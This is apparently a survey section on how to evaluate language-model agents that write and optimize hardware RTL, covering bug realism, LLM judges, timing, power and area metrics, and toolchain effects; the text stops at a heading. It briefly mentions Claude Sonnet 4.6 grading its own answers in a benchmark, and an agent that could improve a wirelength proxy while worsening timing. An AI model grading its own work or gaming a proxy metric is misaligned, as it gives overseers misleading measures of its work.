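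A testbench's score depends on which bugs the evaluator plants, because easy ones make it look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared artificial bugs with real errors by language models in the same 42 designs. Twelve models that reviewed the code missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. They read the code and did not run tests, so testbenches might show a different gap. Failed submissions from earlier benchmarks are a readily available source of realistic bugs, but an evaluator should first confirm that they are faulty. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty modules behaved exactly like the reference and had failed their tests only because of simulation quirks.

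When a generated testbench rejects a design, the error could be in the design or the testbench. The verification agent in *PRO-V-R1* (2025) asks a language model to decide which. This can prevent false alarms, such as when the testbench numbers a signal's bits from 0 and the design numbers them from 1, but it makes the verdict depend on the model's judgment.

### Grading by a language model

A language model can grade work for which no automatic test exists. *ChipLingo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to mark short answers to questions about EDA tools. Given the question and a reference answer, the model marks each response right or wrong. This is sensible because two correct answers can use different words. The paper reports high agreement with human reviewers but gives no figure, which makes the claim hard to use. A model should also not grade its own answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.6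 did in PDAGENT-BENCH.

Judging RTL is harder, since a single wrong signal can break a circuit. Mahmud tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct and one faulty version. He gave each model the specification and one module at a time, without access to tools. Eleven of the models each accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. These models often misapplied Verilog's rules or cited requirements that were not in the specification.

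The best judges rarely accepted faulty modules or rejected correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. But when most submissions are correct, even a moderate rate of false rejection can make most rejections wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted no faulty modules but rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. If an agent submitted 1,000 designs and 950 were correct, this judge would reject all 50 faulty designs and about 125 correct ones, so roughly 70% of its rejections would be mistakes.

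Weaker judge models do better when asked to give their reasons before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it was asked to reason first and to trace the signals step by step. The tracing instruction did not help when the verdict came first. A majority vote over five answers from the same model did not improve accuracy either, because the model usually repeated its mistake.

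These modules were mostly as short as those in VerilogEval. Nobody has shown that a judge can follow stored values through the 20,000 or more lines of a full decoder, where AIChipBench's hardest errors occur. For RTL, a language model is therefore more useful for choosing which designs to test first or explaining a failed test than for deciding whether a design passes.

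## Measuring timing, power and area

EDA tools can calculate a circuit's speed, area and power use, but the results depend on conditions the evaluator chooses, especially the clock period and the assumed signal activity. A comparison between an agent's design and another is therefore fair only if it uses the same conditions for both.

### Slack, WNS and TNS

A timing tool adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and compares the signal's arrival time with its deadline, called the required time. The difference is the slack:

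slack = required time − arrival time

VLSIDA's *Reporting Timing*, a tutorial on the OpenROAD tools, calculates the timing of a path in a circuit with a 10-nanosecond clock. The clock signal reaches a flip-flop after 0.68 nanoseconds. The flip-flop takes 0.72 nanoseconds to change its output, and a buffer adds 0.34, so the signal reaches the circuit's output at 1.74 nanoseconds. Whatever is connected to that output needs the last 2 nanoseconds of the cycle, so the deadline is 8.00 nanoseconds. The slack, which is the time left before the deadline, is 8.00 − 1.74 = 6.26 nanoseconds.

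The worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the path that misses its deadline by the most. The total negative slack (TNS) measures how widespread missed deadlines are. Altera's *Report Setup Summary Command*, a help page for the company's FPGA software, defines it as the sum of the worst negative slack at each failing endpoint (a register or output where paths end). If several late paths end at the same register, only the worst one counts. If three registers have worst slacks of −0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 nanoseconds, the WNS is −0.4 and the TNS is −0.5.

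The shortest clock period at which the circuit would work follows from the WNS:

shortest period = clock period − WNS

With a 1.0-nanosecond clock and a WNS of −0.4 nanoseconds, the circuit needs a period of 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4 nanoseconds. This formula applies only to the current netlist and to paths that have a full clock cycle. Synthesis tools generally do little to speed up a path that already meets its timing constraint, so a design with positive slack could often run faster if synthesized again with a shorter clock period. To find a design's maximum speed, the evaluator has to repeat synthesis with shorter and shorter periods.

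A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next register is still storing. A slower clock doesn't fix this error, so evaluators need to check for it separately.

### Power depends on what the circuit is doing

A chip uses power in three ways. Switching power charges and discharges the wires, internal power is lost inside the cells when they switch, and leakage flows through transistors that are turned off. For a single wire, the switching power is

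P = ½ · α · C · V² · f

where C is the wire's capacitance, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity, the average number of times the signal changes per clock cycle. The tool can work out the capacitance from the layout, but the activity depends on the data that the circuit processes.

The circuit in VLSIDA's tutorial uses 0.912 milliwatts with the tool's default activity. When the inputs never change, it uses 0.455 milliwatts, nearly all of it in the clock network and flip-flops. VLSIDA gives the default activity as 0.5, but setting the inputs to 0.1 only lowered the total to 0.908 milliwatts. The default was probably close to 0.1, since going from 0.1 to zero halved the power. The tutorial instead attributes the small drop to the small size of the design. An evaluator should set the activity explicitly instead of trusting the documentation.

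A more accurate method is to record the signals during a simulation and give the recording to the power tool. The estimate is only as representative as the test being simulated. For example, if the test never uses the multiplier, the multiplier appears to use almost no power.

Different groups can report very different power figures for the same design. *Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured RTLLM's reference designs with open-source tools and compared the results with another group's published figures for the same code. The median difference was 0.6% for area, 8.2% for delay and 31.3% for power. For one design, the published power was 35.7 mW, but *Alpha-RTL* measured 1.4 mW. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to assumptions about activity and reporting, so it gives only ratios between a new design and the reference.

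A ratio cancels only errors that affect both designs equally. If an agent adds logic that keeps unused parts of a circuit from switching, a tool that assigns the same activity to every wire won't measure the benefit. Errors in a single measurement also remain in the ratio. *Alpha-RTL* presents a method that trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, while searching for a better version of each design. Its main result is a 65.1% reduction in the product of area, delay and power. For an 8-bit adder, the product fell to 1.4% of the reference value. If all three measures had fallen equally, the adder would take up about 12 square micrometres, the area of a 3-bit comparator in the same benchmark. A smaller reduction in area would require even larger reductions in delay or power. Zhou and colleagues mention that the timing tool reported a delay of zero for a few designs, which is a more likely explanation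 than such an efficient adder.

### Cell area and look-up tables

The usual measure of an ASIC's area is cell area, the total area of its logic cells in square micrometres. The chip must be larger, because the cells need space between them for wiring. If they fill 70% of the available area, the layout needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times the cell area.

On an FPGA, the tool counts how many of the chip's fixed hardware resources the design uses. The reference design for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 decoder in AIChipBench uses about 61,600 look-up tables (LUTs), 79,300 flip-flops, 151 memory blocks and 224 arithmetic blocks. Evaluators often report only the LUTs, but an agent can lower that number by moving a multiplication into an arithmetic block. This may be a good decision, but it uses more of another resource, so a fair report includes all four counts.

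### Why both designs need the same clock

Designers can usually make a circuit faster by making it larger. A fast adder, for example, may calculate the upper half of a sum twice, once for each possible carry from the lower half, and then pick the right result. Synthesis tools make similar trades automatically, using stronger cells and more buffers when the clock period is short and saving area when it is long. A design that is 10% smaller and 10% slower may be no better than the original, since the original might shrink just as much at the slower clock. Clock speed affects power more directly, since halving the clock frequency halves the switching power even if the circuit is unchanged.

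*PipeRTL* (2026) presents a compiler step that moves registers to better positions. It doesn't use a language model, but its test procedure is sound and would also work for an agent. For each of ten designs, the paper tried different clock periods, chose one close to the shortest that synthesis could meet, and used it for both the original and the modified version. On average, the modified versions had 7.1% less cell area, used 6.6% less dynamic power, and had 2.3% less delay on their slowest paths, so the average area saving can't have come from giving up speed.

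Two designs given the same clock target may not both meet it. The original branch predictor needed 428 picoseconds with a 400-picosecond clock, while the modified version needed 382. The comparison is still clear because the modified version is also smaller. If the smaller design had missed the clock, its area would have been little evidence that it was better. Evaluators should always report slack next to area and power.

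*LLM-VeriPPA* (2025), which presents a system for generating Verilog, instead measures power and area at the shortest clock period each design can meet. This describes a single design well, but it puts the faster design at a disadvantage in a comparison, because that design's power and area are measured at a faster clock. Measuring both designs at several shared clock periods would be more informative, but it takes more tool runs.

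### What a percentage gain in WNS means

Papers often express timing improvements as a percentage of the initial WNS, which can make them look much larger than they are. Suppose a circuit has a 1.0-nanosecond clock and an agent improves its WNS from −0.4 to −0.2 nanoseconds. WNS improves by 50%, but the shortest workable clock period falls by only 14%, from 1.4 to 1.2 nanoseconds, and the highest frequency rises by only 17%, from 714 to 833 MHz.

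The percentage also depends on the clock. The table shows the same improvement, from 1.4 to 1.2 nanoseconds, with three different clock periods.

| Clock period | WNS before | WNS after | Gain in WNS | Reduction in shortest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 ns | −0.7 ns | −0.5 ns | 29% | 14% |
| 1.0 ns | −0.4 ns | −0.2 ns | 50% | 14% |
| 1.3 ns | −0.1 ns | +0.1 ns | 200% | 14% |

Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, report an average WNS gain of 103.27% over 16 designs. Their system uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to rewrite parts of the RTL or change the synthesis algorithm. They shortened each design's clock period until the initial WNS was about −0.4 of the period, which makes the percentages comparable between designs and easy to convert into changes in the shortest period at which a design can run. That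 shortest period starts at about 1.4 times the clock period, so each percentage point of WNS gain shortens it by about 0.29% (0.4/1.4). The average gain of 103% therefore corresponds to a shortest period about 30% lower, which is still a large improvement.

Nine of the 16 designs still miss their clocks, even though the average gain is above 100%. The average is that high because gains continue to count after a design has met its clock. One processor design went from a WNS of −8.9 nanoseconds to a slack of about 18 nanoseconds, a gain of roughly 300%. Excluding it lowers the average to about 90% and changes which competing method comes second. RTLScout averages 55% and Dr. RTL 52% when the design is included, but RTLScout falls to about 40% and Dr. RTL rises to about 55% when it is left out.

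Ouyang and colleagues also report 1.23% less area and 13.26% less power. They used the same clock for the original and new designs, but every original design missed it by a wide margin. Those designs were too slow to use, so their area is a weak baseline. A more useful baseline would be the area of the original designs when synthesis has to meet the clock period that the new designs achieve.

### HQI: quality relative to a reference design

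Fu, Karri and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, combine area and delay in a Hardware Quality Index (HQI). In February and March 2026, they gave 32 models 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM, with five attempts per task and no tools. A design that fails to compile, synthesize or pass simulation scores zero. For the others, the researchers calculate a cost relative to an expert's reference design:

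cost = 0.5 · (area / reference area) + 0.5 · (delay / reference delay) + 0.1 · (extra warnings)

HQI = 100 / cost, up to a maximum of 100

Extra warnings are synthesis warnings beyond those the reference produces. A design with 20% more area, the same delay and one extra warning has a cost of 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2 and an HQI of 83. One extra warning therefore adds as much to the cost as 20% more area. HQI doesn't include power or a clock target. A design that is 20% smaller and 20% slower than the reference scores 100, even if it is too slow for the intended clock.

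Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with an HQI of 85.1 when counting the best of its five attempts at each task, and 78.5 for an average attempt. Fu and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate hardware quality by up to 15 points, but their figures suggest that most of this gap arises because HQI gives more weight to complex tasks, while the pass rate in their comparison counts every task equally. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the largest gap, with an ordinary pass rate of about 54% and an HQI of 39.6. Giving complex tasks more weight lowers its pass rate to 40.9%, almost the same as its HQI.

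HQI is within five points of the weighted pass rate for all 32 models, so it mostly measures how many tasks a model solved. This is expected because the modules are tiny and leave little room for good or bad design choices, and the cap prevents a design from earning credit for beating the reference. HQI would probably be more useful for larger designs, without the cap, and with the quality of the passing designs reported separately from the pass rate.

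### Estimates during placement

After synthesis, the tool can only estimate the delay of the wires between cells. Placement programs also rely on estimates, because routing every candidate placement would take too long. A common estimate is half-perimeter wirelength, which is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points a wire must connect.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested how well such estimates predict the finished layout. Their benchmark of 20 circuits, ChiPBench, is unrelated to the RTL benchmark ChipBench. They ran six placement algorithms, none of them language-model agents, and completed each layout with OpenROAD. The table shows results for two of these algorithms, relative to OpenROAD's own placement, on ariane133, a processor with 132 macros (large blocks such as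 memories).

| | AutoDMP | MaskPlace |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength between macros | 31% | 165% |
| Final wirelength | 83% | 115% |
| Final power | 97% | 104% |
| Final area | 98% | 101% |
| Size of the final timing violation (WNS) | 197% | 70% |

AutoDMP looks better than MaskPlace on every measure except timing, where its violation is almost three times as large. According to the paper, the flow added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout when it tried to repair the timing, which saved area and power but left the circuit slower. Part of AutoDMP's advantage in power and area therefore comes from having fewer of the buffers that would have improved its timing.

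Across the circuits, estimated wirelength after full placement had a correlation of 0.92 with final wirelength but −0.02 with WNS. The estimate did not predict timing, because a layout with short wires on average can still have a long wire on its slowest path. Estimates for the macros alone were worse, with correlations of 0.47 with final wirelength and −0.19 with WNS. The plots cover only eight circuits, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, an agent that receives only estimated wirelength as feedback could improve that estimate while making the chip slower.

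### From synthesis to a running chip

After routing, the tool can calculate delays from the actual wires. This calculation is usually the last measurement of an ASIC before manufacture, but an FPGA design can run on a real chip within hours, so evaluators can check the estimates against hardware.

Wang and colleagues did this for AIChipBench, using an AMD FPGA card. They optimized the 0.8-billion-parameter decoder to overlap more of its work and compared this version with the baseline at three stages. The efficiency gain is the increase in tokens per joule.

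| Stage | Throughput, baseline → optimized (tokens/s) | Gain | Power (W) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | 3.999 → 4.479 | 12.0% | 8.98 → 9.33 | 7.8% |
| After routing | 3.999 → 4.455 | 11.4% | 8.95 → 9.27 | 7.5% |
| On the card | 3.985 → 4.457 | 11.8% | 8.98 → 9.27 | 8.5% |

The estimates were good in this case, although the optimized design met its 126 MHz clock in only one of three routing runs with different seeds, and averaged 125.3 MHz. Single measurements on the card showed efficiency gains from 3.5% to 13.6%, varying much more than the averages, so one reading would not have been enough.

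The researchers also measured eight of the agents' designs and three other reference designs on the card. Measured average power ranged from 0.6% below to 3.5% above the post-routing estimate. These estimates used signal activity from the design's actual work. The 31% disagreement in *Alpha-RTL* doesn't conflict with this result, because it was between two sets of estimates with different assumptions. About a third of the baseline's total power also goes to the card's memory chips, whose power hardly depends on the details of the agent's design. The eight agent designs were those with the largest estimated gain from each agent for each of two decoders, so they are not a random sample.

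### AIChipBench's optimization track

In the second part of AIChipBench, the agent receives a correct decoder and has to make it faster without making it much larger. Throughput is

R = f / C

where f is the clock frequency and C the number of clock cycles per token, including time spent waiting for memory. With a 126 MHz clock and 31.5 million cycles per token, the 0.8-billion-parameter decoder produces 4.0 tokens per second. An attempt counts as improved if the design is still correct, its throughput is at least 5% higher, and it uses at most 2% more LUTs. All designs use the same model of the external memory. This matters because doubling the memory bandwidth would speed up the unchanged decoder by 14%, about as much as a typical successful agent did.

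The same four models, again in MathCode, each made 96 attempts on each of four decoders, for a total of 1,536. The results date from November 2026.

| Model | Correct, of 384 | Improved | Improved after routing | Median gain among improved designs | Agent-hours per improved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 294 | 184 | 168 | 14.5% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 260 | 151 | 146 | 17.0% | 31.6 |
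| GPT-6 Astra | 199 | 123 | 109 | 12.9% | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 111 | 105 | 12.2% | 43.0 |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest acceptance rate when agents had to build or adapt a decoder, but it did best at speeding one up. The researchers' own optimized versions of the two Qwen decoders were 12.0% faster, and the typical successful agent achieved about the same gain.

Overall, 965 attempts ended with a correct design, and 569 met the criterion. The 571 attempts that ended without a correct design had all started with one. In 377 of them, the agent ran out of time, tool calls or tokens while its design was broken. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used all 420 tool calls over almost nine hours and ended with a faulty design that was also 5% slower than the original. As in IC-Atlas, saving the last correct version would prevent most of these failures, but it would increase the number of improved designs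 only if the agent had already found a good version.

The researchers then placed and routed every correct design three times, with different seeds, and applied the criterion again at the clock speed each design reached. Of the 569 improvements, 495 still met the criterion and 74 did not, while 33 other designs now qualified. A slightly slower clock can disqualify a design with a small gain. For example, a design that is 6% faster at 126 MHz is only 4.3% faster if it reaches 124 MHz. Forty of the 965 designs were also disqualified because they failed to complete all three routing runs.

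The LUT limit probably explains many of the other changes. It is 2% above the starting design's LUT count, which also changed after routing.

| Decoder | Change in the starting design's LUT count after routing | Improvements lost | Improvements gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.1% | 28 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.3% | 14 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.4% | 19 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.8% | 13 | 21 |

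More agent designs newly qualified on the decoders whose starting design grew more. Four decoders are too few to prove the connection, but the pattern suggests that many designs were close to the limit and that a change of about 1% in the baseline was enough to change whether they qualified. An evaluator who can't route every design should at least route those near a limit, and publish the measured gains along with the number of successes.

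## Comparing results from different toolchains

Timing, power and area figures depend on the toolchain (the EDA tools, their versions and settings, and the PDK), and so does the measured benefit of an agent's work. In *CktEvo* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 rewrote eleven open-source designs to reduce the product of area and delay. The average reduction was 10.50% with the open-source synthesizer Yosys, but only 1.77% with Synopsys's commercial synthesizer, Design Compiler. Both experiments used the same model and cell library.

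### Why the same code gets different numbers

Many different netlists can implement the same RTL. The synthesizer searches for a small and fast one, and some synthesizers do this better than others. When Shi and colleagues synthesized the eleven original designs for a 130-nanometre process, the circuits from Yosys were on average 4.0 times as large as those from Design Compiler and 2.9 times as slow. For a hardware security module, the agent cut the delay under Yosys from 11.61 to 7.55 nanoseconds, but Design Compiler reached 2.88 nanoseconds with the original code.

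No fixed factor converts Yosys results into Design Compiler results. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a 16-bit divider that is 2.4 times as large when synthesized with Design Compiler as with Yosys, probably because Design Compiler was given a 1-nanosecond clock target and optimizing for that speed took a lot of area.

Results also differ between layout tools. In *Strengthening the Foundations of IC Physical Design and ML EDA Research*, Chhabria, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2024) tuned a commercial flow and the OpenROAD flow on three designs. They also tried OpenROAD's layout tools on the commercial synthesizer's netlists. The table shows the shortest clock period, in nanoseconds, for each design and flow.

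| Design | Commercial flow | Commercial synthesis, OpenROAD layout | OpenROAD flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption core | 0.582 | 0.694 | 0.915 |
| Ibex processor | 1.123 | 1.654 | 2.313 |
| JPEG image compressor | 0.616 | 0.899 | 1.360 |

Replacing only the synthesizer closes 55% to 66% of the gap. OpenROAD has changed since 2024, so the gap may be different now.

Even within one tool, the settings can determine whether an edit is an improvement or a trade-off between size and speed. Design Compiler has an ordinary mode, `compile`, and a more aggressive one, `compile_ultra`. Lu and colleagues rewrote a 64-bit arithmetic unit and synthesized both versions under several settings. With `compile_ultra` and a 1-nanosecond clock period, the new version was 5% smaller and both versions met the timing target. With `compile` and a 0.1-nanosecond clock period, the new version was 42% smaller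 but missed the target by 0.74 nanoseconds, compared with 0.51 for the original.

A new version of a tool can change the numbers as well. The power calculation in OpenSTA, OpenROAD's timing and power tool, changed between 2023 and 2024, so versions from before and after the change can report different power for the same layout. Version differences can also stop an agent's commands from working, as in the PicoRV32 study.

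A different PDK changes every figure because it supplies different cells. Evaluators also choose a corner, which is the assumed transistor speed, voltage and temperature. Susan and colleagues, for example, used typical transistors at 1.0 volt and 125 °C. A design that meets its clock target at one corner can miss it at another.

### Improvements the synthesizer would have made anyway

Lu and colleagues describe a rewrite that makes no difference in Design Compiler, a commercial synthesizer. The original code adds two 8-bit numbers, computes the sum plus 0 and the sum times 1, and adds those two results. The "optimized" version doubles the sum, which takes no logic gates because it only shifts the bits by one place. Design Compiler produces the same 106 cells from both versions. If a weaker synthesizer kept the original's second adder, an agent would get credit for removing something that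 Design Compiler removes by itself.

The example comes from the benchmark in *RTLRewriter* (2024), which used Yosys for its evaluation. Lu and colleagues resynthesized 43 pairs of designs from that benchmark, each with an inefficient version and one that engineers had optimized. The Design Compiler results are for a 1-nanosecond clock.

| Synthesizer | Optimized version better | Same | Mixed | Worse |
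|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | 13 | not applicable | 6 |
| Design Compiler, `compile` | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, `compile_ultra` | 13 | 21 | 1 | 8 |

The drop from 24 to 16 is partly due to a stricter comparison, since Lu and colleagues compared only the number of cells for Yosys but also power and timing for Design Compiler. But two designs are less likely to tie on several measures than on one, so the rise in ties from 13 to 21 shows that `compile_ultra` removes many of the differences.

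Lu and colleagues also resynthesized code that language models had written for this benchmark. Under Yosys, the RTLRewriter system improved 8 of 12 designs and GPT-4 improved 6 of 13. Under `compile_ultra`, each improved only 3, so RTLRewriter no longer led in the number of improved designs, though these numbers are small.

Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2027), in *ARES*, a paper released in July 2026 ahead of a January 2027 conference, cite this study as their reason for using a commercial synthesizer. ARES is an agent that repeatedly edits a working design, and switches the language model to deeper reasoning when progress stalls. It measures each new version with Design Compiler and with PrimeTime, another Synopsys tool, which calculates the power. The cell library is Nangate's open 45-nanometre library, so that no factory's confidential data reaches the language model. The score is

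score = (area / original area) · (power / original power) · (delay / original delay)

where delay is the shortest clock period that the synthesizer can achieve, and the area and power are those at that clock. On three test designs, ARES lowered the score by 22–28% with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and by 18–34% with GPT-5.5 in Codex. A 25% reduction corresponds to about 9% each in area, power and delay. Since Design Compiler had also optimized the original code, these gains are more convincing than equal gains under Yosys would be. However, the paper's description of the synthesis flow does not give the tool's version or compile mode, and the results from Lu and colleagues show that the mode can decide whether a rewrite counts as an improvement.

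The small gain in *CktEvo*, 1.77% with Design Compiler, supports the choice of a commercial synthesizer. Shi and colleagues found that Design Compiler often turned the old and new code into the same netlist, and three of the eleven designs did not improve. They ran the agent again for Design Compiler instead of resynthesizing the code it had written for Yosys, so the two tools' results come from different edits. The Yosys edits would probably have gained even less under Design Compiler, because the agent chose them without feedback from that tool.

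Open-source synthesis tools can produce better circuits when they run for longer. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) used an agent and open-source optimizers to improve a 16-bit floating-point multiplier. Across the resulting designs, the best area fell from 116 to 77 square micrometres and the best delay from 1,530 to 949 picoseconds. A control left the code unchanged and ran the logic optimizer ABC 700 times, for 20 minutes each. Its best results were 89 square micrometres and 1,000 picoseconds, so extra synthesis effort alone achieved 69% of the area reduction and 91% of the delay reduction. But on a larger circuit, a dot-product unit, the full system cut the delay by 37% and the control did not reduce it at all. Agents seem to contribute most when a design needs a different architecture, which synthesizers do not search for.

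A strong synthesizer can't fix a poor architecture. Susan and colleagues used Cadence's commercial synthesizer, Genus, on a controller that Claude had written. The code passed their equivalence check, but the circuit had 5.7 times the area of the reference, with almost the same timing slack.

A weak synthesizer can also understate an improvement. Lu and colleagues created RTL-OPT, a benchmark of 36 pairs of original and optimized designs in which the optimized version should still be better after strong synthesis. Across the 34 pairs with results from both tools, the optimized versions had about 15% less total area under Design Compiler's `compile_ultra` and 10% less under Yosys. One optimized adder-subtractor was 29% smaller than the original with Design Compiler but 23% larger with Yosys. According to the paper's summary, no optimized design is worse under Yosys, but seven have more cells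 than the originals in the detailed results.

Xu, Li and Wang (2025) used only Yosys in *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*. They took 153 pieces of RTL and made each more complicated without changing its behaviour, for example by adding states to a traffic-light controller. Then they asked language models to optimize both versions. For code with state machines, Yosys alone turned the complicated versions into circuits with 2.93 times the original area. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten the complicated code, the area was 0.55 times the original. That is 81% less than the area for the complicated code and 45% less than the original. The larger reduction includes the removal of complexity that the researchers had added, some of which a stronger synthesizer might also remove.

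Xu and colleagues conclude that language models are no better than conventional tools on this kind of code. That conclusion fits the results for GPT-4, whose circuits had 7.93 times the original area, but not the results for Claude.

### What dividing by a baseline repairs

In an invented example, two agents try to shrink the same circuit. Agent A removes duplicated adders, which a strong synthesizer would also do. Agent B stores some values in fewer bits because they never get large.

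| | Weak synthesizer | Strong synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,000 µm² | 700 µm² |
| Agent A's code | 750 µm² (25% smaller) | 700 µm² (no change) |
| Agent B's code | 850 µm² (15% smaller) | 595 µm² (15% smaller) |

Agent A produces the smaller circuit with the weak synthesizer, and agent B does with the strong one. If one paper tests agent A with the weak synthesizer and another tests agent B with the strong one, their areas of 750 and 595 square micrometres aren't comparable, because the strong synthesizer makes every circuit smaller. Calculating each agent's percentage reduction from the original code's area in the same toolchain removes that advantage. But the reductions are 25% for agent A and 15% for agent B, so a company that uses the strong synthesizer would choose agent A, which has no benefit with that tool.

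As with power estimates, dividing one version's result by the other's cancels only what affects both equally. Changing the synthesizer affects both versions equally for agent B's edit but not for agent A's. The average gains of 10.50% and 1.77% in *CktEvo* suggest that real edits are often like agent A's. A percentage from one toolchain is therefore a poor predictor of the percentage in another.

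The solution is to run both agents in the same toolchain, starting from the same original code. Cuyckens and colleagues did this to compare their system, ARES, with two earlier ones on the control unit of an encryption core. On a score where lower is better, ARES averaged 0.731, Dr. RTL 0.771 and REvolution 0.977. The score includes power, which Dr. RTL does not try to reduce, so the comparison slightly favours ARES.

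Dividing by a baseline also becomes ambiguous when an agent can change both the RTL and the synthesizer, as in the system from Ouyang and colleagues, because the ratio combines the effects of both changes. An evaluator can separate them by running the old and new RTL through both the old and new synthesizers. The new RTL benefits people without the new synthesizer only if it also outperforms the old RTL in the old synthesizer.

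### Which published results can be compared

Published studies use many different toolchains. Three more examples are *HYPERHEURIST* (Ahir, Bhat and Doboli, 2026), which searches for better versions of eight small RTLLM designs; *FormalRTL* (2026), which presents a group of agents that write formally verified RTL; and *ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025), which compares FPGA designs.

| Study | Synthesizer | Cell library | Conditions |
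|---|---|---|---|
| Ahir and colleagues | Design Compiler V-2023.12-SP5 | 90 nm | Same clock for all versions of a design |
| *LLM-VeriPPA* | Design Compiler, `compile_ultra` | ASAP7, 7 nm | Shortest clock period for each design |
| Cuyckens and colleagues | Design Compiler | Nangate, 45 nm | Shortest clock period for each design |
| Lu and colleagues | Design Compiler in both modes; Yosys | Nangate, 45 nm | 1 ns and 0.1 ns clocks for Design Compiler |
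| *FormalRTL* | Yosys | Nangate, 45 nm | Place and route in OpenROAD |
| Arnold and colleagues | Yosys, with ABC | ASAP7, 7 nm | Several clock targets, timing from OpenROAD |
| Guo and Zhao | FPGA synthesis | None | Number of look-up tables |

No two of these studies report directly comparable areas or delays. ARES and RTL-OPT come closest because they use the same synthesizer and library, but their designs and clocks differ. ARES and FormalRTL share only a library, as do LLM-VeriPPA and RTLScout.

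Some papers still compare results from different toolchains. Ahir and colleagues list their results next to figures copied from the RTLLM paper. For a counter that counts from 0 to 12, they report an area of 43.6 square micrometres and a power of 45.6 microwatts, while the copied figures are 46 square micrometres and 4,400 microwatts. Rewriting the counter can't cut its power by 99% while barely changing its area, so different clocks or assumptions about signal activity are much more likely explanations.

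Arnold and colleagues make a better comparison, between their multiplier and a published one synthesized with Cadence Genus and the same PDK. Their finished circuits are smaller and faster. But both the code and the tools differ, and their circuits received 243 processor-core hours of extra optimization in the final phase, so the result does not show that the agent wrote better RTL.

### Open or commercial tools

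The main advantage of open tools is that anyone can rerun the evaluation and inspect every step. An agent can also run many copies of the tools at once without licence fees. Yosys is the right synthesizer for the test if a team will build its chip with an open flow. A saving the agent makes is then real for the team, even if Design Compiler would have made it anyway.

Commercial licences may limit what an evaluator can publish. Sigasi's *Dear Mr. Rhines, Dear Mr. De Geus, Dear Mr. Tan*, an undated open letter to the heads of three EDA vendors, quotes a Synopsys licence that bans customers from disclosing benchmark results to third parties. According to the letter, the other large vendors have similar clauses. Synopsys' *Terms and Conditions* for its hardware products also contain such a ban. In a software licence, Synopsys (2018) forbids customers to disclose comparisons with other products.

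These documents do not settle the current terms for Design Compiler. A later agreement can also expressly replace Synopsys's general licence, so customers may have different terms. Researchers also differ in what they disclose. Lu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues name Design Compiler and publish its results next to those of Yosys. Chhabria and colleagues name no vendor for their commercial results, and they removed the tools' headers and renamed every cell and wire before publishing the design files. Evaluators should read their own contract and, if it has such a clause, get written permission before running the experiments.

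The most practical compromise is to let the agent work with open tools, then synthesize the original and final code with a commercial tool. This takes two commercial runs per design instead of hundreds. The agent may miss edits that help only with the commercial tool, since it gets no feedback from that tool. Evaluators without a commercial licence can at least run the open synthesizer for longer on the original code, as Arnold and colleagues did, to see how much of the gain remains.

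### What to fix and publish

An evaluator should keep the toolchain the same for every agent and baseline, and publish enough detail for others to rebuild it:

- **Versions:** the exact release or source-code commit of every tool, including the ones that calculate timing and power.
- **Scripts:** every command, option and environment variable. "Design Compiler with `compile_ultra`" is not enough, because Shi and colleagues, for example, also turned on an option that lets the tool move registers.
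- **Constraints:** the clock period, the delays at inputs and outputs, the electrical loads and the assumed signal activity.
- **PDK:** its release, the cell library and the corner.
- **Container image:** a file that packages the open tools with the software they need. The evaluator should give its digest, a hash of the contents, because a label such as "latest" can point to a different image a month later.

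Commercial tools can't go into a public image, but the evaluator can publish the netlists, logs and reports they produce if the licence allows it. If a netlist uses an open cell library such as Nangate's, anyone can check its area in Yosys and its timing in OpenSTA, which are both open-source.

The evaluator should also publish the results for the unmodified code. Anyone repeating the experiment can then synthesize that code first, which takes one run and no language model. If their results don't match the published ones, the toolchains differ, and it is better to find out where before paying for agent runs.

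## Accounting for seeds and run-to-run variation

Agents and layout tools both vary from run to run, even when the toolchain is held constant, so a single result reflects chance as well as the agent's skill. An evaluator has to know how much results typically vary between repeated runs before calling a difference an improvement.

### Where the variation comes from

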